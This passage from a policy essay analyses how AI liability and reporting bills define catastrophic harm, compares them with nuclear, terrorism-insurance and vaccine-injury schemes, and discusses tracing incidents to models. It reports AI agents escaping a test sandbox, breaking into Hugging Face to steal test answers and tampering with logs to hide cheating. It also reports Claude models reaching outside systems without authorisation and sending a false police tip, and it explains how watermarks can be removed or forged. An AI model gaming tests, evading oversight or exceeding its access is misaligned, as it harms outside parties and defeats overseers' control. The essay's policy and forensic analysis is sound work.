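Now suppose Birch's model wrote only the emails that tricked hospital staff into giving up their passwords, and people did the rest. Under the ARCH Act's "caused by", Birch would argue that the gang caused the harm and could have written the emails itself. "Materially enabled" is easier for a claimant, because supplying an important means of attack should be enough. "Materially contribute" may be looser still, since a contribution can be substantial even if the attack would have succeeded without it. None of these texts defines its phrase, so a court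 would decide how much help is material.

An early draft of SB 1047 had a more informative test. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it that March, the draft covered capabilities that could enable harm in a way "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This compares the attack with a world that has no covered models, so Birch could not excuse itself by saying that the gang would otherwise have used Alder's model. Under "caused", both companies can make that argument about each other. But the test measures what a model could do for someone, not what it did for this gang. A model that would greatly help a beginner may barely help skilled attackers. By August the drafters had switched to "caused or materially enabled", which doesn't specify any comparison.

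### Information that was already public

SB 1047 and SB 53 both exclude harm from information people could have found elsewhere. Without such an exclusion, a developer might be liable for harm from facts available in any library. But the exclusion covers information a model outputs, not actions an agent takes, so it would do little for Alder. The exclusion matters more when a person follows a model's instructions, especially for weapons.

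A model that turns forty published papers into one working protocol is a hard case. SB 1047's exclusion might apply, because an ordinary person can download the papers. SB 53 requires the public version to be in a "substantially similar form", and forty separate papers probably don't meet that requirement. Under SB 1047, a developer could also point to the same information in a model below the bill's size limits. SB 53 disregards information from any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), however small. This is an improvement, because otherwise developers could defend a new model by pointing to information from models that others had released carelessly.

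SB 1047 and SB 53 both have a second exclusion, for harm done in combination with other software. SB 1047 applied it when the model had not materially contributed to the other software's "ability" to do harm, so Alder could have argued that the program that locked the records would work just as well without AI. SB 53 applies it only when the model did not materially contribute to the harm itself, and an agent that breaks in and runs the program plainly contributes. SB 3444 has neither exclusion, so a developer's immunity could cover harm from a recipe available through a search engine.

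### What happens at the threshold

Birch's model killed or seriously injured 120 people, just above the 100 at which SB 3444's immunity would begin. If their claims averaged $1 million, the bill could eliminate all $120 million of Birch's liability.

This would reverse the usual arguments in court. The families' lawyers would try to show that 21 of the injured were not seriously hurt, which would reduce the total to 99 and end the immunity. Birch would argue that its model had seriously injured them. The bill doesn't define "serious injury" (neither does SB 53), so both sides could argue their case.

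Timing would matter too. After Birch's third attack the toll is 90, and any of those victims could sue for negligence. The fourth attack brings the toll to 120 and could end their claims. SB 3444 has no rule for suits already under way. A negligent company would have a reason to delay settling while the toll was still rising.

### The ARCH Act's circular definitions

Because the ARCH Act covers only models capable of catastrophic harm, a catastrophe would be strong evidence that the Act covers the model that caused it. In the hospital case, whether the disruption was "significant" would help decide both whether the Act covers the model and whether its developer is liable.

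This result is defensible, because the bill is meant to cover models that cause catastrophes. The greater problem is that neither a developer nor its insurer can tell in advance whether the law applies. SB 53, by contrast, directs California's Department of Technology to prefer tests that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can verify when it recommends changes to the definitions of covered models and developers. Whether a model could cause a catastrophe is hard for a company to judge before training and hard for outsiders to verify.

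The other limits on coverage have drafting problems. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes covered models as trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bill applies that figure to the developer. A company that has carried out one training run of that size could therefore be liable for a much smaller model if that model is capable enough. The exclusion for single-purpose tools refers to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines.

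The right to sue is more troublesome. It belongs to "any person suffering catastrophic harm", but a widow has lost one person, not a hundred. A court would probably let her sue, because the bill allows people to claim "individually or as a member of a class" and aims to give victims a remedy. The infrastructure clause makes it harder for families to sue, because it covers harm that "results in" disruption, whereas the hospital patients died as a result of the disruption. The hospitals fit that wording better than the families do. The claim must also arise from a "violation" of a section that imposes liability but doesn't forbid anything. It would be simpler to give a claim to anyone who suffers injury, bereavement or loss in an event that meets the definition.

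### Harms that are hard to count

Some of the most informative events injure nobody. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A California emergency official told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

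Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois define the same four kinds of reportable incident, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody may know whether this has happened until after an investigation, which the report is supposed to prompt. The broader July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", so Hugging Face's costs might have qualified.

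Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The bill's text gives him some support. It required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of controls, demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk increased. A reporting duty is the only one of these tools that suits a near miss, because a court can't award compensation when there is no loss.

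Slow or scattered harm is also hard to count. If a model tricks ten million people out of $150 each, the losses total $1.5 billion. SB 53 lists theft by false pretense, but each theft looks like a separate incident. The ARCH Act allows the losses to be added together, but it refers to "damage to property", and stolen money is arguably lost rather than damaged.

Purely financial loss raises a similar problem in the hospital case. If $300 million of the $700 million is revenue the hospitals lost while they were closed, SB 1047 could have counted it, because the bill referred simply to "damage". The other three texts tie their figures to property, and lost revenue probably doesn't qualify. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, avoids the problem by listing financial injury and emotional distress as harms, with no minimum. The Future of Life Institute's separate product liability bill also defines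 a frontier model without group totals, and includes severe psychological harm.

### Can better drafting close the gaps?

The most direct remedy is to lower the threshold or use several. Arnold and Llerena recommend broad categories for light duties, such as a short report, and narrow ones for more onerous disclosures. For example, a state could require a report of any serious loss of control but reserve strict liability for ten deaths or more. But officials may then receive more reports than they can use. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. In a liability law, each new tier also gives the parties another threshold to dispute. Even so, the case for a lower reporting threshold seems strong, because an unnecessary report does far less harm than an undeserved judgment.

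A residual clause would cover harms that arise in ways the drafters didn't foresee. SB 1047 had one from its early drafts until the veto, for other grave harms of comparable severity. The objection is that developers can't test for an unnamed harm, and a court would have to decide after the event what was comparable. Sixty deaths from botched updates seem comparable to sixty deaths from a cyberattack, but it is less clear whether a billion-dollar fraud would be. This uncertainty is easier to defend when the clause gives victims a claim than when it exposes a developer to penalties. In SB 3444, a residual clause would extend the immunity to these other harms.

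Finally, legislators could let a regulator update the definition. This option is appealing because of what Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls an "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is set up to be updated only in part, although a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations on which models and developers the law should cover, but the statute doesn't require any on the definition of catastrophic risk. The recommendations on coverage take effect only if the legislature acts on them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that amendments answering opponents' concerns had removed the attorney general's power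 to change the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

The case against letting an agency change the definition is stronger when the definition decides who pays. By lowering a threshold from 100 deaths to 50, the agency could, without a vote in the legislature, make developers pay victims hundreds of millions of dollars more under a strict liability law, or save them as much under an immunity law. Applying changes only to later accidents would remove the worst unfairness, but companies would still lobby the agency over every number. The agency would also need evidence for its changes, and under SB 53 it would seldom receive reports of near misses.

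## What happened when nuclear, terrorism and vaccine laws listed harms in advance?

American laws on nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and vaccine injuries already list harms in advance. Under the nuclear and terrorism laws, special rules apply only after an official declares that an event meets the definition, and no official has ever done so. The vaccine programme decides each injured person's claim separately and has paid out about $5.6 billion.

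### Three Mile Island

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays for nuclear accidents in the United States. In 1966 Congress added special rules for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a serious accident that spreads radiation beyond the plant. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, declares one, victims don't have to prove negligence, defendants can't blame a victim's own conduct, and victims get more time to sue. But according to the Commission's *Determination* (1980) on the accident at Three Mile Island, victims must still prove that they were injured, how much they lost and that the accident was the cause.

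The Act requires both a substantial release of radiation and substantial damage, each outside the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences* defines both requirements in numbers, with doses in rems, a unit of radiation's effect on the body.

| Part of the test | Any one of these is enough |
|---|---|
| Substantial release | Someone outside the plant received, or could have received, more than 20 rem to the whole body, 30 to the thyroid or 60 to the skin (other organs have their own limits); or contamination above set levels on 100 square metres of property |
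| Substantial damage | Five people dead or in hospital within 30 days with clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material; or losses of $2.5 million for one person or $5 million in total; or losses of $5,000 each for 50 people and $1 million in total |

The release test applies to an event made up of "one or more related happenings", which is more helpful than "single incident" alone, the wording in SB 53. At Three Mile Island, the Commission treated six weeks of releases as one accident and said any large release during the later clean-up would be a separate accident.

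The regulators expected almost any accident that met the damage test to meet the release test too. Their rules still say that the release limits are so low that an accident that stays below them is extremely unlikely to do substantial damage. But in March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the governor advised some people within five miles to leave. The accident heavily damaged the reactor and disrupted life for miles around, but it released little radiation. The largest dose anyone received was probably about 75 millirem, less than a two-hundredth of the whole-body limit.

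The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff also calculated doses for a hypothetical person who kept moving to wherever the radiation outside the plant was strongest. Even those doses were 4 to 25 times below the limits. Lawyers for local residents proposed using a hypothetical child who stayed downwind at the site boundary through 43 days of iodine releases, and whose thyroid dose might have exceeded the limit. The Commission rejected this as unrealistic. In April 1980, more than a year after the accident, it voted five to nothing that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

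The Nuclear Regulatory Commission never decided whether the damage from the Three Mile Island accident was substantial. Residents were claiming for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, which were all hard to estimate, and the Commission doubted that Congress had meant to count losses that no substantial release of radioactive material had caused. But the threshold for total damage was $5 million, and the Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000) puts payments for the accident at more than $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs.

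The decision followed the rules, but the rules did not cover the accident's main harm. Something similar could happen under an AI law that requires both a listed mechanism and a large loss. If a company shut down a region's hospital computers because it feared that its agents had escaped control, patients might die from the shutdown even if the agents had done nothing.

The decision had a limited practical effect. Victims had already received compensation for most direct evacuation costs by the time the Commission ruled. Residents also sued over cancers, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled against ten test plaintiffs because they couldn't show that they had received enough radiation to cause their illnesses. A declaration in 1980 would have removed the need to prove negligence, but the plaintiffs would still have had to prove causation.

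The Commission had reservations about its own criteria, and in 1985 it proposed three alternatives. Two would have cut the whole-body limit to 5 rem and measured damage partly by things officials can count quickly, such as the number of people evacuated or out of work. Power companies objected that this would extend a rule for exceptional accidents to ordinary ones. In 2000 the Commission dropped all three because it had decided that the existing criteria, though hard to apply, matched what Congress intended. The title of Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) suggests that the advocacy group, which had asked for new criteria in 1979, was unimpressed.

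The damage thresholds still date from 1968, and inflation has cut their real value by almost nine-tenths. The Commission did not update them, although it had the power to do so for decades and a prominent accident to learn from. This weakens the case for relying on an agency to fix a bad definition in AI law.

### Nuclear insurance and the single operator

Victims of a nuclear accident can draw on the Act's insurance whether or not the Commission declares an extraordinary occurrence. In 1979, private insurance, contributions from other power companies and a government indemnity together made $560 million available. For large reactors, the industry's contributions have since replaced the government's share. The operator of a large reactor now buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million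 for each of its reactors. With around 95 reactors, these contributions could total about $15 billion.

Liability for one accident is capped at roughly the total of the two layers. Beyond that, Congress must consider whether to provide more. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, but it leaves victims of a very large accident dependent on a political decision. Because the second layer makes each operator help pay for its competitors' accidents, it gives each one a reason to care about their safety.

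Most other countries with nuclear power also channel liability to a single operator. Under the international conventions, victims can normally sue only the company that runs the plant, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident. The United States does this less directly. Victims can sue the supplier, but the operator's insurance covers the supplier too. In either system, victims don't have to work out which contractor made the mistake before they can be paid. But a careless supplier may escape most of the cost, unless the operator can recover it by contract.

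Channelling could similarly spare victims of an AI accident from dividing the blame among a developer, a cloud provider and a company that adapted the model. But legislators would first have to choose who counts as the operator. A nuclear plant has one licence holder, whereas a developer may train a model, a software company may build an agent on it and a hospital may run the agent on its own computers. The developer usually knows most about the model, but the hospital decides which systems and data the agent can access.

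### The Boston Marathon bombing

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers around $45 billion, and many of them then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and commits the federal government to sharing the largest losses.

An attack qualifies only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attack must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States (with a few exceptions, such as American aircraft abroad), and be part of an effort to coerce the population or the government. It must also cause more than $5 million in insurance losses. The Treasury Secretary can't delegate the decision, and no court can review it, under the statute reprinted in the House Committee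 on Financial Services' *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026).

Even after an attack is certified, the government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost insurers at least $200 million that year, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Each insurer also has a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. An insurer with $1 billion in those premiums and $700 million in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, and the government would pay $400 million. Cover stops once total losses reach $100 billion in a year. The government can later recover some or all of its payments through a surcharge on business insurance.

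In April 2013, two bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Most people considered this terrorism, but the Treasury neither certified the bombing as an act of terrorism nor announced a review. Seventeen months later, the Treasury was still saying only that the Secretary had not determined that an act of terrorism had occurred, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014).

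The reason was apparently the money threshold. GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report from Congress's audit office, cites Massachusetts insurance officials who put insured losses in the relevant lines at $2.1 million. Some insurers had been unsure whether the bombing failed to qualify because of the amount of loss or the bombers' intent. Injuries counted only to the extent that they caused insured losses in those lines, so an attack that maimed hundreds of people could fall below a threshold that a fire in an empty warehouse would pass.

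Losses of $2.1 million were too low for the government to pay anything, even if the Secretary had certified the bombing. But insurers had copied the federal definition into their own policies, so the decision also affected private claims. WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported that a business owner with terrorism cover had a $9,000 claim denied because the bombing had not been certified, and that the owner cancelled the cover.

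Certification would have hurt other businesses, because many policies for customers who decline terrorism cover exclude certified acts of terrorism. The U.S. Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”* (2015) acknowledges that certification can reduce what those customers receive. As under Illinois's SB 3444, some victims are better off if the event doesn't qualify. Insurers could similarly adopt an AI law's definition of catastrophic harm in their contracts, so drafters who think they are writing a reporting rule may end up deciding whether a business is paid for property damage.

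After the Boston Marathon bombing, insurers wanted a deadline for the Treasury Secretary to decide whether to certify an attack as terrorism. Seven of the nine comments the Treasury received for its 2015 study either recommended a deadline or said the Secretary could reasonably decide within a set period. The Treasury resisted a rigid deadline because investigators may need time to establish an attacker's motive. Britain's Treasury has 21 days to decide after a formal request, up from 10 before 2015. The American rules now require public notice within 30 days after the Secretary begins a review, but the Secretary can take as long as necessary to begin one.

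A bill from the House committee would have required a decision within 90 days of that notice. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the attack could not qualify. The nuclear rules have a similar default, although the Commission can extend the time. Such a default protects the government from paying by accident, but it also lets officials deny victims the law's benefits by doing nothing. Under an AI immunity law, the same default would favour victims, because they would keep their ordinary claims unless an official acted.

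The committee's bill would also have raised the $5 million threshold to $10 million from 2029; an earlier version proposed $25 million. *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that the two chambers' bills differed on key thresholds. *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that on 8 December 2026 the House passed the bill to extend the programme to 2034, which the Senate had approved in September, and sent it to the president.

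The Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* records that the Treasury has never certified an attack or made a payment under the Act. Businesses paid about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. The promise of federal money still seems to have achieved the Act's main purpose, which was to keep terrorism insurance on sale. The Treasury finds that such insurance remains generally available and affordable. But the certification process has never been used for a large attack, so there is little evidence about how well it would work when billions of dollars depended on it.

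### The Vaccine Injury Table

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program uses a list differently, to replace proof of causation. Since 1988, people who believe a covered vaccine seriously injured them have generally had to file a claim with the programme before they can sue the manufacturer. Claims go to the US Court of Federal Claims, where judicial officers called special masters hear them. The Department of Health and Human Services reviews the medical records and may concede or contest the claim.

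The Vaccine Injury Table pairs each vaccine with injuries and the period in which symptoms must begin. A 2017 revision added Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, if it begins between 3 and 42 days after a seasonal flu vaccination. If a claimant's symptoms begin on day 20, the special master presumes the vaccine caused them. The government can defeat the presumption only by proving something else was responsible.

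If the symptoms begin on day 50, the claimant must prove causation. A federal appeals court set the test for this in 2005, in *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services*. Margaret Althen developed inflammation of the optic nerve, and later of the brain, after a tetanus vaccination. These injuries were not on the Table. The court required a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in Althen's own case, and a suitable interval between vaccination and injury. She had to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused her injuries, but didn't need published studies confirming the theory. The court reasoned that Congress had created the programme for a field where direct proof is often unavailable.

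This makes the Table's cut-offs less harsh than a threshold of 50 or 100 deaths. Someone who misses the window by a day can still claim from the same fund by providing better evidence. The cut-offs also depend only on what happened to that person, not on how many other people were harmed.

A presumption is most accurate when the listed injury is rare without the listed cause. Guillain-Barré syndrome is a borderline case. Researchers commonly estimate that flu vaccines cause one or two extra cases per million doses. About 15 in a million people develop the syndrome each year for other reasons, or about 1.6 per million over the 40 days in the window. On these figures, the vaccine causes between 38% and 55% of the cases in the window, so the presumption may be wrong about half the time.

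That error rate is tolerable partly because no single company has to pay for it. HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs the programme, says the money comes from a tax of $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose of measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is taxed $2.25. The fund pays medical expenses, lost wages and reasonable legal fees. Awards have no overall limit, but the fund caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000 and sets the death benefit at the same amount. Claimants don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless or that the vaccine was defective.

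HRSA (2026) reports that people had filed 30,096 claims by August 2026. The programme had found 13,310 compensable and dismissed 13,360. The success rate is low partly because about 5,000 claims alleged that vaccines caused autism, and these failed after special masters rejected the theory in a series of test cases. More recent claimants have succeeded much more often. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 successful claims out of 1,713 decided between June 2024 and November 2025.

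These figures don't show how often vaccines cause injuries. HRSA's *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Monthly Statistics Report* (2025) counts a claim as compensable if the government concedes it, a judge or special master rules for the claimant, or the two sides settle. Of the 1,452 recent compensable claims, the government conceded 592 and settled another 691 without conceding them. The programme can often pay people without resolving the scientific dispute, which helps claimants but makes its payments poor evidence for adding injuries to the Table.

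A separate programme for pandemic vaccines and other emergency treatments is far harder on claimants. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 8,004 decisions by June 2026. Only 149 claimants were eligible, and 90 had received money. This is partly because most claimants had no injury table to rely on. The programme also requires stronger evidence, generally gives people only one year to file, and has officials rather than a court decide claims. A table would probably have helped, but many claims would still have failed because of missed deadlines or missing records.

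Who writes the list also matters. The health secretary can change the Table by regulation, which allows the kind of updating that the nuclear rules never received. In 1995, after reviewing the medical evidence, the department removed seizure disorders from the injuries listed for the whooping cough vaccine. Claimants with those disorders then had to prove causation themselves, although Congress had not voted on the change. The process did at least separate two jobs that the terrorism law gives to one official, because the department writes the general rule in advance and a court decides whether a particular person meets it.

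### Where the comparison with AI fails

A radiation leak comes from a known site with a licensed operator, and inspectors can measure the radiation at the site's fence and compare it with the normal level. An AI model may run in several data centres at once, or on a stranger's computer if its developer has released it for download, and no instrument measures how much it contributed to an attack. An AI law therefore can't rely almost entirely on location to attribute harm, as nuclear law can.

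The terrorism law would not cover most of the AI disasters discussed so far because it depends on motive. The gang that attacked twelve hospitals wanted ransom money, not political change. An agent that breaks a hospital's computers by mistake fits the definition even less, because it requires an act by "an individual or individuals". An attack by a terrorist who used a model could be certified, but the model's role would not affect whether the attack qualified.

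The Vaccine Injury Table depends on repeated use of much the same products. Doctors have given billions of doses, so researchers can compare how often an illness appears with and without a vaccine. A catastrophe caused by a frontier model may happen only once, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone has studied the event. Vaccination records also usually show what a patient received and when. Courts would need an equally reliable record of which model acted before they could presume that it caused the harm.

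A table might still work for smaller failures that happen often. Suppose researchers studied 10,000 hospital software updates by AI agents and a similar number by human administrators, and found that staff lost access to medical records within an hour of 60 of the agents' updates and 10 of the administrators'. If the updates were otherwise comparable, the agents would have caused about 50 of the 60 lockouts that followed their updates, or 83%. A legislature could reasonably presume that an agent caused any lockout within an hour of its update and let its developer or deployer prove otherwise. The evidence for such a rule would come from ordinary accidents, nearly all far too small to count under a catastrophic harm law.

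## How can investigators tell which model caused the harm?

The hospital examples so far have assumed that investigators know which developer's model did what. When Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that AI agents had broken into its platform that month, it had a detailed record of what the agents had done but did not know whose they were. OpenAI identified them as its own four days later, and how it did so is a good guide to what attribution requires.

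### What each company's records showed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. The company could use more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct the order of the attack, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, but it could not identify the model from them. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

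Even this record was better than most victims could expect. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company recovered about 17,600 actions from logs the agent had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. A more careful attacker might have left nothing there. Hugging Face also needed a capable model to read the logs. The commercial models it tried first blocked the material as dangerous, so it used an open-weight model and finished in hours what would usually take days.

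According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in their research systems, but nothing yet linked the activity to Hugging Face.

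The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's models on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from a storage account that the agents had used on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. It also reported that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

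Investigators got this evidence by matching a credential, an account and a server name across two sets of records, not by recognising a model's style. Each match would be fairly weak alone, since credentials leak and an attacker can plant a server name to incriminate someone else. The matches were convincing together, especially alongside OpenAI's records of its agents' actions. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the server name, or whether anyone there had recognised it before OpenAI called.

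Only OpenAI's records could show how its models had divided the work. OpenAI (2026) at first described a combination of models "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. Its president, Greg Brockman, then suggested that others were involved, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The technical report, published in August, identified two. An internal research model did most of the work, while agents using GPT-5.6 Sol did smaller tasks, such as running code on one Hugging Face server and copying a few rows of private data. A third model attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but OpenAI does not count it as part of the Hugging Face intrusion.

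This division could matter in court even though one company developed all three models. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, though the tested version ran without its usual safeguards, and the research model was never meant for release. Product liability covers only products the defendant sold, so a claimant using it would need to know which model, and which version of it, did the damage. A negligence claim over how OpenAI ran the test would depend less on which model was responsible.

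Outsiders had limited opportunity to check OpenAI's account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents had tried to tamper with logs to disguise their cheating on the test. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent could not alter it. State officials may also examine the records more closely. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states asked it to preserve documents.

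### Third parties named by mistake

The early accounts were less reliable about the other companies involved. Modal, a cloud computing company, appeared at first to be a second victim, but Hugging Face then clarified that the agents had used an unsecured program belonging to one of Modal's customers and that Modal's own infrastructure was intact.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises the corrections Hugging Face made on 30 July, which also cleared two security tests, ExploitGym and CyberGym, of blame. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's use of it. The program on Modal was named CyberGym, but an unknown third party had put it there and added an access point that the original lacks. OpenAI later said that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from this one.

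Each of these mistakes happened because a log usually records a name or an address, and investigators have to work out who controlled it at the time. Someone who sued Modal based on the first reports would have sued the wrong company. The corrections took only days because all the companies were cooperating, which they might not do if a hundred people had died.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

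Hugging Face at least knew that it had been attacked. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had detected anything. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office complained that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months and that Anthropic had begun looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

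The search also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, in a set that its first scan had overlooked. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic, a first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those in a second pass. The new scan found no other cases as serious as the first four.

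Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reported less serious behaviour. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and did not name the organisations. But CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had notified the city's police on 7 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had filled in a form on a police website on 18 July, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, who found it in their records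 once they knew to look for it.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer traced it to its model | Had the victim noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Yes |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April 2026 | 24 July | Two of the three victims had not; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January 2026 | August | Not disclosed |
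| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | No |

The Philadelphia police had the tip for 81 days without knowing that an AI model had sent it. If a false tip had led to a wrongful arrest, the person arrested might have sued the police without learning that a model was involved. Investigators would examine deaths far more thoroughly, but they might still start by looking for a human culprit or an ordinary software fault.

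Transcripts are strong evidence of which model took an action, but the reasoning a model writes in them is much weaker evidence of why it acted. In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation because it had relied too much on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

### Provider logs and account records

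When a developer runs a model on its own servers, the best evidence is probably its logs, which can contain the prompt, the answer, the time, the account and the exact version of the model. A victim can send several developers the times of an attack, along with distinctive commands or credentials from the victim's own logs, and ask each to look for a match. A match on a long, unusual string at the right second is unlikely to be a coincidence. The absence of a match is less informative, because the developer may have deleted the record or never made one.

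Providers agree not to keep some business customers' prompts or answers. They can also turn off logging by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters and logging on platforms where contractors rated Claude's answers. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had access between May 2025 and April 2026.

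Account and payment records help identify the person behind the model, but they can mislead. A reseller's account may serve thousands of users. Agents in the Hugging Face attack used credentials belonging to people who had nothing to do with it, so an investigator who relied only on the account name would have accused a victim. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude registered an account with a disposable email address, and investigators could not have traced the account name to a real person.

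Investigators can sometimes identify the model without the provider's help, but only if the attacker was careless. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a hacking campaign against at least 14 companies. Researchers reconstructed the campaign from recovered logs and found that Claude did most of the work, while Codex, an OpenAI product, had a smaller role.

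### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a well-known method. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before the model generates each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into green and red lists, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers see ordinary text, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the green tokens.

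If each list contains half the vocabulary, a text of T tokens with G green ones gets the score

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4).

A 200-token text without a watermark should include about 100 green tokens. If 130 are green, the z-score is about 4.2, and chance would produce a count that high in less than one text in 50,000. If someone rewrites half of the watermarked passage by hand, the expected count falls to about 115, which chance would produce in about one text in 50. That would still be useful evidence about a single suspicious email, but an investigator who scanned a million unmarked documents with a threshold of 115 would get about 20,000 false matches.

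The method is much less useful for the command that cancelled the hospital passwords. In a 20-token command, 13 or more tokens will be green by chance about one time in eight. Commands must also follow a fixed syntax, so the software can rarely choose a green token over a red one. Watermarks work better for phishing emails, false news reports and long written instructions than for an agent's actions.

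Providers can use watermarks at scale. Dathathri, See, Ghaisas and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, tested Google's watermark on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini models and found that users rated marked answers about as highly as unmarked ones. Security is a greater problem. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev spent less than $50 on queries to learn enough about a watermark to remove or forge it, with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery is particularly worrying in a lawsuit because an extortion gang could use Birch's model to write its emails and add Alder's watermark, and Alder would have to explain the match.

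### Statistical fingerprints

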